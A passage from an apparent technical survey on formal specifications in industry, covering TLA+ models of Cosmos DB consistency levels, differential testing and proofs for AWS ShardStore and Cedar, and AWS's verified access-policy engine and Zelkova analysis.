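Under bounded staleness, the history is unlikely within one region, because a read consults two of the four copies and only one copy lacks B. For it to occur, the client would have to read from two regions, or another region would have to take over after a failure.

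Microsoft describes session consistency as the most widely used level. It relies on a session token, which records the latest version of the data a client has seen. The client receives an updated token after every write and sends it with its reads. If a copy of the data is older than that version, the client tries another copy.

### From the first models to a client's view

The Cosmos DB team published its first TLA+ models in 2018. Their introduction, *High-level TLA+ specifications for the five consistency levels*, explains that the team wrote them because English descriptions are prone to error. In two of the models, a single client reads and writes a counter. *TLA+ for the general model with multiple clients across different Azure regions* describes a third, which records every client's reads and writes in a history and checks that history against each consistency level.

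The team also used TLA+ on the database's internal design. In Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, Dharma Shukla of Microsoft recalls a critical bug in the algorithm for accepting writes in several locations. The team found it while writing the specification, before writing any code.

Hackett and two colleagues wrote a new client-level specification in about two person-months. One of them, Joshua Rowe, is a principal engineer on Cosmos DB. The other two drafted the specification from the public documentation, then repeatedly asked Rowe what was wrong with it and revised it until he had no more corrections. The final version is 390 lines long, including comments and blank lines.

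It represents the whole worldwide database as a single list of writes, with three numbers:

- *r*: every copy has all the writes up to position r.
- *c*: the writes up to position c are *durable*, meaning that they will survive failures.
- *epoch*: how many times the database has lost data in a failure.

At any moment, r and c may move forward as copying proceeds. The database may also lose writes from the end of the list, but only those after position c, and the epoch then goes up by one. The specification doesn't include regions, machines or messages.

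At most levels, a read of an item may return any member of the set

{the item's latest value at or before position i} ∪ {all its values after position i}

and the levels differ in the choice of i. Eventual consistency and consistent prefix use i = r, and bounded staleness uses i = c. Session consistency uses the larger of r and the position in the client's token. Strong consistency uses i = c and drops the later values, so only one result is possible.

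In the example, the list is A, B, and no write has reached every copy, so r = 0. A read under eventual consistency may return A, B or nothing. A client that sends the token from its second write has i = 2 and can get only B. Under strong consistency, the database doesn't confirm the second write until c = 2, so a read after that confirmation can return only B.

Hackett and colleagues checked 14 safety and 10 liveness properties, which they took from the documentation, the earlier models and their own design. The model checker searched every case with up to six writes in the list and also checked random runs of up to 100 steps.

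### When the sources disagreed

The documentation, the earlier models and Rowe did not always agree. Hackett and colleagues checked refinement between their specification and the earlier models, and found that theirs allowed everything the earlier models did. It also allowed more, because the earlier models left out data loss and some of the weaker kinds of read.

Rowe used his knowledge of the database to correct drafts of the specification. One draft treated a strongly consistent write as happening all at once. He explained that each copy starts serving a value as soon as it receives it, so a client reading at a weaker consistency level can see a write that is still in progress and may later disappear. Correcting this took two or three days.

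In other cases the specification allowed something that looked like a mistake, and Rowe confirmed that Cosmos DB could do it. For example, the database may report that a write has failed, and the client may later read the value anyway. Also, if customers configure strong consistency and then make individual reads at the bounded-staleness level, those reads may see any number of unfinished writes. This is because the database limits staleness by holding back writes, which it doesn't do under strong consistency.

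A model checker can help with this kind of review by producing a strange run that the specification allows, so that an engineer can judge whether the real system could produce it. It can't show runs that the specification wrongly forbids. The mistake about strong writes was of this second kind, and it came to light because Hackett and colleagues described its consequences to Rowe in conversation. Such mistakes are also more dangerous for customers, who write programs on the assumption that forbidden things never happen.

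### Two errors in the documentation

Microsoft's documentation had promised more for consistent prefix than Cosmos DB delivered. It said that if a client wrote A, B and C in that order, readers would never see A then C, or B then A then C. Hackett and colleagues showed that both were possible. A client sees A then C by reading once after the first write and once after the third. The history with four copies shows how it can see B before A.

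Without those two exclusions, the documentation did not distinguish consistent prefix from eventual consistency for single writes to one item. One of the product team's earlier models already used the same rule for both, but the documentation still made the stronger promise. Microsoft has since rewritten the documentation to say that single-document writes "see eventual consistency" under consistent prefix.

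The other problem was a set of 13 bullet points about how guarantees depend on the region a client uses. Twelve assigned either consistent prefix or eventual consistency, so they seemed redundant. The remaining one equated bounded staleness with strong consistency for clients that read in the region where they write. This equivalence fails if the region goes down and another takes over without the latest writes.

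Microsoft accepted these arguments for single reads and writes but kept the bullet points. Consistent prefix does differ from eventual consistency for transactions (groups of writes that take effect together), which the specification doesn't cover. A reader who relied on the specification alone would have treated the two levels as the same, though some customers need to distinguish them.

Microsoft has not corrected all of its material. The introduction to the TLA+ models still summarises consistent prefix as returning "some prefix of all the updates, with no gaps". In the training page *Consistency levels*, Microsoft still seems to promise ordered reads at this level without mentioning transactions.

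### An outage with no broken component

An outage in one of Microsoft's own Azure services prompted the work. The service's dispatcher saved the details of each task in Cosmos DB and put the task's identifier on a queue. A worker took the identifier and looked up the details, but sometimes found nothing. Most requests still succeeded, so the overall error rate looked normal, and it was a customer who noticed the problem after 26 days. The outage lasted 28 days and affected thousands of subscriptions.

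Engineers ended the incident by reversing a recent change. According to the 2022 paper, the change had moved the reads to a different region from the writes. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* (Hackett, Rowe and Kuppe, 2023) instead describes performance improvements that shortened the time between write and read. In both accounts, the worker was now asking for the details before they had reached the copy it read from. The incident report didn't explain what in the design made this possible, and the service's owners began a redesign expected to take years.

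The service used session consistency, but the dispatcher and the worker didn't share a token, so the worker was entitled only to eventual consistency. Hackett and colleagues added a dispatcher, a queue and a worker to their existing specification, which took about one person-day. The model checker found this run:

1. The dispatcher starts to write the details.
2. Most copies save them, but not all.
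3. The database confirms the write, and the dispatcher puts the identifier on the queue.
4. The worker reads without a token, from a copy that doesn't have the details, and finds nothing.

When Hackett and Kuppe changed the model so that the dispatcher sent its token along with the identifier, the checker found no more failures. In *Turning an incident report into a design issue with TLA+*, they point out that reversing the earlier change had only made the problem rare again. With the token shared, the details could still be lost, because session consistency doesn't guarantee that a confirmed write survives a failure.

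The owner of the incident report was not surprised by the cause, but was pleased that someone could demonstrate it so clearly. The specification therefore served to confirm a suspicion and test a repair. Microsoft's current documentation states plainly that a client without a token gets eventual consistency, and a careful reader might reach the same diagnosis from that. Still, the service's developers had relied on a guarantee they didn't have, even though they worked for the company that sells the database.

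Hackett and colleagues recommend routinely adding a model to incident reports. AWS's engineers did something similar after the DynamoDB outage of October 2025.

### Whose word counted

In practice, Rowe's agreement settled what went into the specification. He knows the database well, but he is one engineer and a co-author of the paper. Hackett and colleagues concede that only more manual review could find an error the reviewers missed.

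They relied much less on observed behaviour. They never ran Cosmos DB to compare its results with the specification, and they considered trace validation impractical for a system so large and complex. The outage is the only real event they compared with the specification in detail. Reproducing it is weak evidence by itself, because a specification that allowed any result would also reproduce it. More encouragingly, the failure disappeared once the two programs shared a token, although this happened in the model, not in the service.

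When the published promise conflicted with what the database did, Microsoft changed the promise. This was probably sensible, but it means that customers could not have relied on the old wording to find out what Cosmos DB would do. A corrected promise is still valuable to them, because if a strongly consistent read returns an old value, they can point to a guarantee and a formula instead of arguing about what the engineers intended, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronRSL.

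As of May 2026, Microsoft still names the TLA+ repository as the source of the "precise definitions". The repository contains both the 2018 models, in which data is never lost, and the later specification, in which the database can lose any write that isn't yet durable. It is therefore unclear which one Microsoft is promising customers.

### What the specification omits

Like AWS's design models, the specification can't show that the code is correct. Hackett and colleagues suggest connecting the specification by refinement to the more detailed TLA+ models that the Cosmos DB team uses internally. They also mention Elle, a tool that sends requests to a running database and checks the results for violations.

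The specification also omits part of what customers buy. Under bounded staleness, a customer can limit the lag by time, to as little as five seconds in a single-region account, but the specification expresses this limit only as a number of writes. It doesn't cover speed, although Microsoft guarantees that 99 per cent of reads take less than 10 milliseconds.

Leaving out the internals makes the specification easier to maintain. Microsoft's documentation now describes a *dynamic quorum*, which lets a strongly consistent database with three or more regions keep running by excluding a region that has stopped responding. The excluded region can't serve reads until it has caught up. A model of the internals would need new steps for removing and readmitting regions, but the rule for strong reads can stay the same because clients still get the latest confirmed value.

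## A simple program as the specification: ShardStore and Cedar

Two teams at AWS run the real system and compare it with their specification, which Hackett and colleagues never did for Cosmos DB. This comparison is central to their methods. Each team's specification is a *reference model* with the same operations as the real system, and the engineers run both on the same random inputs and compare the results (*differential testing*).

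The ShardStore and Cedar teams both argue that engineers will read, run and update a specification if it is a program much simpler than the system. ShardStore keeps customers' data on disks inside S3, and Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe the team's methods in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*. Cedar is a language for stating who may do what in an application. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, says in his talk *Lean* that "a naive program is a specification." Brooker and Desai think that supplying the right answers for tests may be the most important use of formal specifications at AWS.

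### Testing a store against a map

The earlier store, which appends a line to a log for every write, could also run an occasional clean-up that deletes the lines it no longer needs. The table that specified the store can become a reference model, because most programming languages already provide tables, called maps. In the model, Put(a, 5) sets the value of a to 5, and Get(a) returns that value. Clean-up does nothing in the model, because it shouldn't change anything a user can see.

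The programmer has made a mistake, and the store's clean-up keeps the oldest line for each name instead of the newest. Testing might go as follows:

1. A generator produces a random sequence: Put(a, 5), Put(b, 2), Get(b), Put(a, 7), Clean-up, Get(b), Get(a).
2. The test performs each operation on both programs and compares the replies.
3. The replies agree until the last operation, when the map returns 7 and the store returns 5.
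4. The testing tool *shrinks* the sequence. It removes operations and reduces numbers, keeping each change if the two programs still disagree, and ends with Put(a, 0), Put(a, 1), Clean-up, Get(a).

With only four operations left, the programmer will probably look at the clean-up first.

If the test generator picked names at random from billions of possibilities, Get would almost never read one that Put had written. The ShardStore team therefore makes the generator more likely to give Get a name already in use, and favours data sizes close to a disk page, where bugs are common. The team leaves other choices random, because guiding them can build the engineers' assumptions into the tests. Copying the patterns of real customer traffic made no difference.

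### What a crash may lose

ShardStore keeps recent writes in memory before they reach the disk. If the machine crashes, the store loses them but the map still has them, so a plain comparison would report a bug even though the design allows the loss.

Bornholt and colleagues therefore give each write a kind of receipt, which they call a *dependency*, showing whether the write has reached the disk. The rule after a crash is:

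if the receipt shows that a write was on disk, the store must still return its value, unless a later write on disk has replaced it.

Suppose Put(a, 1) reaches the disk, Put(b, 2) doesn't, and the machine crashes. The store is allowed to lose b, but it must return 1 for a.

This rule alone is too weak because a store could lose all its data and still pass if its receipts never showed "on disk". A second rule requires every receipt to show "on disk" after an orderly shutdown.

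Disk errors need a looser comparison too. After the test makes a disk operation fail, the store may return no data but must never return the wrong data. The engineers could have made the model track exactly what each failure destroys, but they judged that such a model would be too much work to maintain.

### Sixteen issues in ShardStore

In 2021 ShardStore held hundreds of petabytes of customers' data and had 44,048 lines of Rust code, excluding tests. Its reference models, one for each main component, had 450 lines in total, about 1 per cent as many. The index, for example, records where each piece of data is on disk. The real index uses a complicated tree, also stored on disk, while its model is a hash map.

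The team split the question of correctness into three parts and checked each separately.

| Property | Lines of checks | Issues found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right results without crashes | 4,860 | 5 | Data could go missing if someone took a disk out of service and later returned it |
| Consistency after a crash | 2,661 | 5 | Clean-up could lose data that was safely on disk |
| Right results when operations overlap | 901 | 6 | Threads waiting for a disk update could block each other |

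As with IronFleet, judging the specification requires reading more than its shortest part, the models. The checks, which are almost 19 times as long, determine what counts as agreement between the two programs, including the allowance for disk errors.

Random inputs are not enough to test overlapping operations, because the result can depend on which thread runs first. The team checks that the code is linearizable by running the same operations in many orders. One tool tries every order but can only handle small pieces of code. Another tries orders at random for larger tests, some of which involve more than a million steps.

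The crash example in the table shows how unlikely a failing run can be. ShardStore begins each piece of data with two fixed bytes and a random identifier, and repeats the identifier at the end. In the failing run, the end of one piece spilled slightly onto a second page, and a crash destroyed only that page. The store then wrote new data there, starting with the two fixed bytes. These happened to match the lost end of the old identifier, so the damaged piece looked whole. As a result, the clean-up skipped the new data and lost it. The developer found this bug by running the tests on a planned change before submitting the change for review.

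Bornholt and colleagues say their work stopped 16 issues from reaching production. By their own descriptions, two of these were errors in the reference models, which customers never use, so 14 were faults in ShardStore itself. That count leaves out any faults that developers found on their own machines, and developers told the team that there were more of those. One of the two model errors is also the team's example of shrinking, in which the tool reduced a failing sequence from 61 operations to 6.

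The checks also have a large gap because the team tests crashes and overlapping operations separately. A real machine can crash while handling many requests at once, but the team found no effective automatic way to test the two together.

### Who updates the models

The formal methods experts on the ShardStore project first wrote models in modelling languages. They switched to Rust after talking with the engineers who would maintain the models. They gave up some expressive power and some ready-made checking tools, but the engineers already knew Rust.

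Engineers also use the models in place of real components in ordinary tests. For instance, they can test ShardStore's request handling with the hash map instead of the real index. They often have to update the model before they can write tests for a new feature, so the model and the code are less likely to diverge, as they had in the Microsoft framework that Howard and colleagues studied.

Two experts worked full-time for nine months on the first models and checks, and a third joined for three months. Bornholt and colleagues report that the engineering team, which had no experience of formal methods, has since made almost all the updates to the models. In 2021, engineers outside the expert group were the last to edit 18 per cent of the lines in the models and checks combined, so most of the lines were still the experts' work.

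### Cedar's model and its proofs

An application that uses Cedar asks it whether a certain person may perform a certain action on a certain object. Cedar decides by consulting policies, each of which either permits or forbids something. In a to-do list application, one policy might permit people to do anything with lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists. Cedar's rule for combining policies is:

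allow the request if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does; otherwise deny it.

No manual defined the new language, so its designers defined it with a program. They modelled the part that evaluates policies, the part that combines the results, and the *validator*, which checks policies in advance against a description of the application's data. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) say in *Cedar* that writing the definition forced them to consider unusual cases and exposed subtle bugs in the language's rules.

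Unlike the ShardStore team, the Cedar team wrote its model in a language that supports proofs, at first Dafny. Amazon Science's *How we built Cedar with automated reasoning and differential testing* illustrates the benefit with a faulty model that allows every request unless a forbid policy applies to it. This model lets forbid policies override permit policies, but it also allows requests that no policy applies to. When an engineer tries to prove that Cedar allows a request only if some permit policy applies, Dafny reports that the proof fails.

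The team moved from Dafny to Lean in late 2023. According to Cedar's proposal for the move (2023), Dafny's automatic verifier suited short proofs about combining policies but not the long proof about the validator, which shows that evaluating an approved policy never causes a type error. That proof needed a lot of detail to stay reliable as the language changed. AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that the Lean version has 4,686 lines and took 18 person-days.

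*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) lists other properties that the team proved: the order of the policies makes no difference, every evaluation ends, and Cedar can safely skip policies that its selection method filters out as irrelevant to a request. The Lean models total 1,673 lines, while the Rust code for the same parts, which customers run, has 11,579.

The team therefore tests the Rust code against the model, using generated inputs. The generator first creates a description of an application, then data that fits it, and then matching policies and requests. If it chose policies and data independently, most policies would refer to people and groups that didn't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise Cedar's error handling. Even with this method, more than a third of the conditions in one typical run were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that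 share to about a tenth.

### What the proofs and the tests found

Proof attempts exposed four bugs in the validator. Testing exposed 21 more across Cedar, but comparing the Rust code with the model exposed only ten of these.

| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at proof | Validator | 4 |
| Comparing Rust code with the model | Evaluating and combining policies | 6 |
| Comparing Rust code with the model | Validator | 4 |
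| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | Reading and formatting policies | 8 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code alone | Validator | 3 |

The other 11 came from tests that need no reference model. One such test prints a policy as text, reads it back, and checks that the policy hasn't changed. The total is a little uncertain, since a poster by Shah (2024), *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, attributes 25 bugs to differential testing and four to failed proofs.

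Disselkoen and colleagues describe each of the ten disagreements, attributing two to errors in the Rust code and one to the model, which wrongly rejected "::", a valid internet address. For the other seven they say only that the programs differed. One of those seven concerned the size of a string. A program can count bytes, or it can count characters in more than one way, and the results may differ for a letter such as é. The two programs counted differently, and no outside document specified which was right. The team decided that the feature would confuse users and dropped it before release.

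Differential testing can therefore also reveal questions that nobody has decided, but only if the two programs handle them differently. It would not have exposed the question about strings if both had counted bytes.

One of the four bugs found through proof made the validator run forever on some inputs. Lean, like Isabelle/HOL, requires a proof that every function terminates. This requirement exposed the bug, which random tests were extremely unlikely to trigger.

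Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that testing missed, including the validator bug. In three cases the tests never called the relevant function. Three more involved malformed policies or descriptions, which the generators didn't produce. In the last three, no test happened to include a triggering input. One of those was in the Rust code for *in*, the operator that decides whether a person belongs to a group. Nightly testing can therefore miss mistakes even in heavily used code, since *in* is central to the language.

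### Sampled inputs

The ShardStore team admits that its tests can miss bugs, and knows of one that they should have found. An engineer had added a cache, and the team's tests used one so large that it never filled up. The tests therefore rarely reached the code that handles data missing from the cache, and a later change introduced a bug there. A reviewer found it by reading the code. When the team made the cache smaller, the tests found the bug automatically, and the team began to measure which code its tests reach.

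Bornholt and colleagues reply that they accepted weaker guarantees to get a method the engineers could use themselves. They considered full verification impractical for a storage system of that size and complexity, and cite a verified key-value store that needed seven lines of proof for every line of code. ShardStore's models and checks together are about a fifth the size of its code. As of 2021, the team knew of no bug that had reached production because random testing missed it.

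Cedar's code is smaller, so proof was a more realistic option. Disselkoen and colleagues considered translating the Lean program into C and running that, but few programmers know Lean, and engineers investigating a failure might have had to work through machine-generated C. They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but found that the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. They acknowledged that this might change. AWS did replace the engine for its older policy language with one written and verified in Dafny, as *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes.

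The objection about tools is weaker in 2026. De Moura describes Aeneas, a translator from Rust to Lean that makes such proofs practical, and both Microsoft and Google use it. But Cedar's developers have not switched to such proofs. De Moura says they still run about 100 million differential tests a night and don't release a version unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

Proof has instead spread to the tools that analyse Cedar policies, for example to check whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. These tools translate policies into logical formulas for an automatic solver. As of 2024, the team had proved this translation correct only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a proof in Lean, which exposed subtle bugs in how the formulas represented errors. After that, modelling five analyses and proving them correct took one working day, and extending the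 proofs to each of three new language features took four to eight days. The production versions of the analyses are again separate code, which developers test against the Lean models. According to AWS's *Prove it part 2*, Cedar is now also used to limit what AI agents may do.

Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers of the University of Otago point out in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) that only testing connects Cedar's model to its engine. They avoid this gap by generating about 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line specification, together with a proof that the code accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, assuming the tools are correct. The method requires a very simple policy language. Theirs can compare a person's role with a minimum level, but it has no wildcards, and the demonstration version allows eight rules. Cedar's designers could not adopt the method without giving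 up much of Cedar's policy language.

### Mistakes in both programs

A model and its code can be based on the same misunderstanding, as seL4's prototype and specification could. In the map example, suppose an engineer mistakenly believes that Put should not overwrite an existing value. If the same engineer writes both programs, neither will overwrite it, and every test will pass. Having different people write them reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since experiments have found that programmers working separately can make the same mistakes.

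Bornholt and colleagues answer that the models are simple and easy to audit. A hash map also has no disk pages or clean-up, so it can't share the mistakes that arise from those. This is convincing for crashes and overlapping operations, where most of ShardStore's issues occurred, but less so for misunderstandings about what an operation should do. ShardStore has some protection against such misunderstandings because it replaced existing storage software in S3 and had to accept the same requests. If a basic operation had behaved differently, other parts of S3 would probably have had problems.

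The team has also tried proving properties of the models, for instance that the index loses an entry only when someone deletes it. Cedar's designers rely on such proofs much more. A statement like "if any forbid policy applies, Cedar denies the request" is short enough for customers to judge without reading the model, though the model is public.

The designers also wrote these properties themselves, though, and a customer may think they guarantee more than they do. When Cedar hits an error evaluating a policy, it ignores that policy. Suppose a company writes a policy that forbids interns from opening private lists, but misspells the name of the field that marks a list as private. Cedar ignores the faulty policy, and if another policy permits the request, an intern can open a private list. The model and the Rust code both behave this way, and the theorem about forbid policies still holds,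 because it covers only policies that apply.

Cedar's designers rely on the validator to report a misspelling before a policy comes into use, although customers don't have to run it. They could instead have made Cedar deny every request when a policy contains an error, but then one misspelling might lock everybody out.

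## The deployed system as the authority: access policies at Amazon Web Services

When the Cedar team found that its model and its engine measured strings differently, it could drop the feature because no customer was using it yet. AWS has much less freedom with its older policy language, which controls access to more than 200 services. By 2019 one engine had been interpreting that language for about a decade, and customers relied on its decisions, including any that nobody had planned. AWS therefore treats the engine's behaviour as the specification. Anyone formalizing the language has to work out what the engine does, and correct the formal version if it differs.

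Many companies with old software have a similar problem. Steinhöfel's *Ever Change a Running System* describes businesses that are reluctant to change a working system but struggle with the cost of maintaining it, often after the original developers have left.

### How AWS decides a request

A policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny) and names *principals* (the people or programs making requests), actions and resources. It can also set conditions, such as which network the request must come from. Names may contain the wildcards `*`, which stands for any number of characters, and `?`, which stands for exactly one. The order of the statements doesn't matter, because AWS allows a request only if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, a rule Cedar later adopted.

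The rule is simple, but single statements can still surprise their authors. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, give the example of a message queue that should accept messages from only one source, "mytopic". An ordinary condition requires the request to name its source and the source to be "mytopic". If the customer adds the prefix ForAllValues to the operator, the condition becomes

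the request names a source ⇒ the source is "mytopic"

A request that names no source satisfies this, so anybody can send messages to the queue.

### Comparing two policies

Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, a tool that translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to *SMT solvers*, programs that either find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist.

One of their examples is a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in a folder called cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. Both policies are only about reading, so the formulas can omit the action. With p for the principal and r for the resource, they are

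X: (p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y: r is in cs240 ∧ ¬(p = student ∧ r = answers)

The solver checks whether X permits anything that Y forbids by searching for values that satisfy X ∧ ¬Y. X permits only three kinds of request, all for files in the folder. The exception in Y covers only students reading the answers, which X doesn't permit either. No values satisfy the formula, so Y permits everything that X does.

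The solver then tries Y ∧ ¬X and finds the solution p = stranger, r = exam. Y was meant for students and assistants, but "everybody" includes anyone on the internet.

Zelkova uses the same kind of comparison to warn customers that their data is public. AWS explains that the tool compares the customer's policy with a special one that allows anonymous access. AWS first had to define "public" itself. According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024), the definition starts from the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted. A policy should name only a limited number of these, and AWS considers it public if it grants access to anyone else.

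The translation into formulas also has to be exact. An engineer might translate the pattern "ab\*bc" as "starts with ab and ends with bc", but the text "abc" meets that description and doesn't match the pattern, because it has only one b and the pattern requires two. Zelkova's formula therefore excludes "abc". Without that exclusion, the tool would produce valid proofs about a slightly different language from the one AWS enforces.

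### Checking the formulas against the engine

Backes and colleagues refer to AWS's documentation for the parts of the language and its operators. They also worked with the teams behind individual services, mainly to develop ready-made checks for those services' users. They describe the formulas and their speed in detail, but report no test comparing the formulas with the engine's decisions.

In a later column, *One-Click Formal Methods* (2019), Backes, Bolignano and colleagues list checking a model against the deployed system among the difficulties of verifying traditional software. They argue that the cloud makes verification easier because one policy language covers every service. A shared language reduces the number of models, but each model can still be wrong.

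Zelkova's long use is part of the case for it. In 2018 AWS's services called it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day, and it answered 99 per cent of questions within 160 milliseconds. By 2022 AWS was sending its solvers a billion queries a day. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues say in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (2025) that AWS has used Zelkova in production for over seven years and tested it heavily, but they don't describe the tests.

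Heavy use exposes some of Zelkova's errors better than others. An owner will probably complain if it wrongly labels a private folder public, but if it wrongly labels a public folder private, nobody may notice until a stranger reads the files. AWS guards against this second error when Zelkova can't reach an answer. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, an undecided policy fails the check, so any mistake in those cases is a false alarm.

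Barnett and colleagues did compare a model with the engine. Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but a request can depend on several, and combining them is harder than it looks. In their example, a role called Ace belongs to account 111 and wants to read from a storage folder that belongs to account 222. The folder's policy allows account 111 but doesn't mention Ace. Ace's own policy allows reading the folder. AWS allows the request, because account 111 may pass its permission on to its own roles. Leaving out explicit denials, the rule is

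Ace's policy allows Ace ∧ (the folder's policy allows Ace ∨ the folder's policy allows account 111)

so the model has to evaluate the folder's policy twice, for two different principals.

The team wrote this model so that each line corresponds to a line of the engine's code, and used Zelkova for the individual policies. They wrote a separate program that follows AWS's public documentation. They then ran the model, the engine and the documentation program on about 1,500 cases, which covered the ways different types of policy can allow, deny or not mention a request.

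The model and the engine agreed every time. The documentation program missed two unusual cases, and AWS kept the engine's behaviour and changed the documentation, as happened with Cosmos DB's consistent prefix. One case combined a deny statement that applies to everyone *except* the principals it names with another type of policy that caps a user's permissions. AWS now warns customers in the documentation to avoid this combination.

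The 1,500 cases are good evidence about how policies combine, but they show little about the details within a policy, such as wildcards and dates, because the team deliberately relied on Zelkova for those.

### A specification for code that already ran

AWS's authorization engine makes over a billion access decisions a second. In 2019, AWS engineers concluded that reviews and tests no longer gave them enough confidence to change it. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin, 2022) gives the example of adding "or" to the policy language. Customers could then write shorter and more direct policies, but a mistake in the change might lock out legitimate users or let in intruders. Testing every combination was impossible, since the guide to the language had 111 pages and a single request could involve dozens of policies.

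The engineers decided to build a verified engine that behaved exactly like the old one. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes the project, which took four years. The team first considered verifying the existing Java code, but the available tools worked poorly on features it used heavily, such as exceptions and data that changes in place. They instead wrote a new engine in Dafny and built their own compiler to translate it into readable Java, so the people who ran the old engine could review the result without learning Dafny.

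The team wrote the specification by reading the old code and its internal and public documentation. They wanted to run the specification as well as prove things about it, but in 2020 Dafny couldn't yet produce the Java they needed, so they wrote a temporary Scala version of about 1,100 lines for testing.

The definition of wildcard matching shows the style of the final specification. It compares a pattern with a text from left to right:

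- If both are empty, they match. If only the pattern is empty, they don't.
- If only the text is empty, they match if the rest of the pattern is all stars.
- If the pattern begins with \*, remove either the star or the first character of the text and continue. They match if either choice leads to a match.
- Otherwise, the pattern must begin with ? or with the same character as the text. Remove the first character of each and continue.

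For "ab\*bc" and "abc", the first two steps leave "\*bc" and "c", which cannot match, whatever the star stands for. The definition is easy to check by hand, but running it can take exponential time, because each star doubles the possibilities. The production version runs in time proportional to the square of the input's length. It is 220 lines long, and half of those lines are annotations for the proof. The engineers proved that the two give the same result for every pattern and text.

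The team first tested the specification with the old engine's own tests, then with randomly generated policies and requests. As with Cedar, they had to write generators that made the requests likely to match the policies. In about three person-months, this testing found 13 differences between the specification and the old engine, and the team corrected the specification.

The engineers also proved 52 properties of the specification, including that a matching deny statement always overrides any allow statements and that two stars in a row mean the same as one.

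### A quadrillion comparisons

The team still worried that its own tests had missed rare differences between the engines. Throughout 2023 it used *shadow testing*, running the new engine beside the old one on customers' real requests and comparing their decisions. It gradually increased the share of requests tested from 0.1 to 100 per cent. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and kept the old one running as the shadow for another month. It found no differences and turned the old engine off.

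Shadow testing exposed seven mismatches, all of which came from the specification rather than the proofs or tools. Some involved unusual uses of wildcards and the representation of Unicode text. The best-documented one involved time. The team had ignored milliseconds, which simplified the specification and proofs. They reasoned that nobody could need such precision because a changed policy can take seconds to reach all of AWS's machines.

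Suppose a policy allows requests up to noon, and one arrives 0.7 seconds late. The old engine denies it, but an engine that drops fractions of a second treats it as arriving at exactly noon and allows it. Such differences occurred with real requests, and the team put the milliseconds back.

The team had a reasonable argument for dropping them, and might have done so in a new language. It kept them because the old engine's decisions counted as correct. The paper describes no disagreement in which the team decided that the old engine was wrong.

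The seven errors had remained undetected after the 52 proofs and all the earlier tests. Without the comparison on real requests, AWS would have deployed a verified engine that sometimes gave customers different answers from the existing engine.

Even 10¹⁵ requests don't prove that the engines are equivalent. They cover only what customers were doing at the time, and many must have been nearly identical. The full comparison could have missed a policy that matters only once a year, for example during an annual audit. Such a gap is less serious than it would be for a new system, because a difference that no request ever reaches affects nobody, but it could still make a customer's audit fail.

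### The case against copying the old engine

The obvious objection to this method is that it writes existing mistakes into the specification. If the old engine wrongly allowed or denied some kind of request, a proof guarantees that the new engine does the same.

The procedure has no safeguard against this. *Transitioning legacy software to be provably correct* (McLaughlin, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), a patent by AWS engineers, describes a general version of it as a loop. Developers observe the old software, write a model of its behaviour, prove that new code follows the model and run both programs side by side. They use any difference to correct the model, and repeat until no differences remain. The patent presents the result as a formally assured path from the customer's intent to the code, but the loop has no step for asking customers what they intended and relies on the assumption that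 the old software already did what they wanted.

AWS's main defence is that changing behaviour customers depend on is itself a failure. Rungta (2024), who presented the new engine in a conference keynote, wrote that it was "absolutely critical that users were not impacted by the change". Customers have usually tested their policies on the live system and adjusted them until they worked. If AWS then "corrected" a rule, some of those policies would stop working, even though the customers had done nothing wrong.

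This is convincing for arbitrary choices, such as how to treat fractions of a second. It is weaker for a mistake that grants too much access, because the people who benefit may be the ones the customer wanted to keep out. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* says that a correct engine follows the public documentation and meets customers' expectations, which would justify fixing the mistake. The published accounts mention no such case, so it is hard to know whether Amazon would fix it or keep the deployed behavior.

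Engineers can also try to prove properties of the recovered specification, and a failed proof can expose a mistake they would otherwise have copied, as failed proofs exposed leaks in CertiKOS. The team does not report finding any unexpected behaviour in the old engine this way. The old engine may have been sound in these respects, but the engineers had chosen to prove 52 statements that they expected to hold.

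Having a specification also makes it safer to change the rules on purpose. In the case of "or", McLaughlin says that proving the new specification compatible with the old one addresses both the risk of locking people out and the risk of letting intruders in. A team that wanted to correct an old mistake could similarly use the two specifications to find which requests the correction would affect, and warn the customers who make them.

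### Letting customers judge the result

Customers want to know what their own policies allow, and mostly don't care whether the language has the best possible rules. They can learn this from a formal account of the existing rules, even if some of those rules are odd. For instance, Zelkova flags the queue with the ForAllValues condition as open to the world because its formula reproduces the surprising rule.

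Many customers, however, can't say formally what they want to check. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, therefore replaced the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?" Their method is the basis of IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019. One of their examples is a policy with three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
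- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

It would be impossible to list every request that this allows, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers alone. The tool instead collects the values that the policy mentions and treats all others as one group, which leaves nine combinations:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
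|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Network B | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
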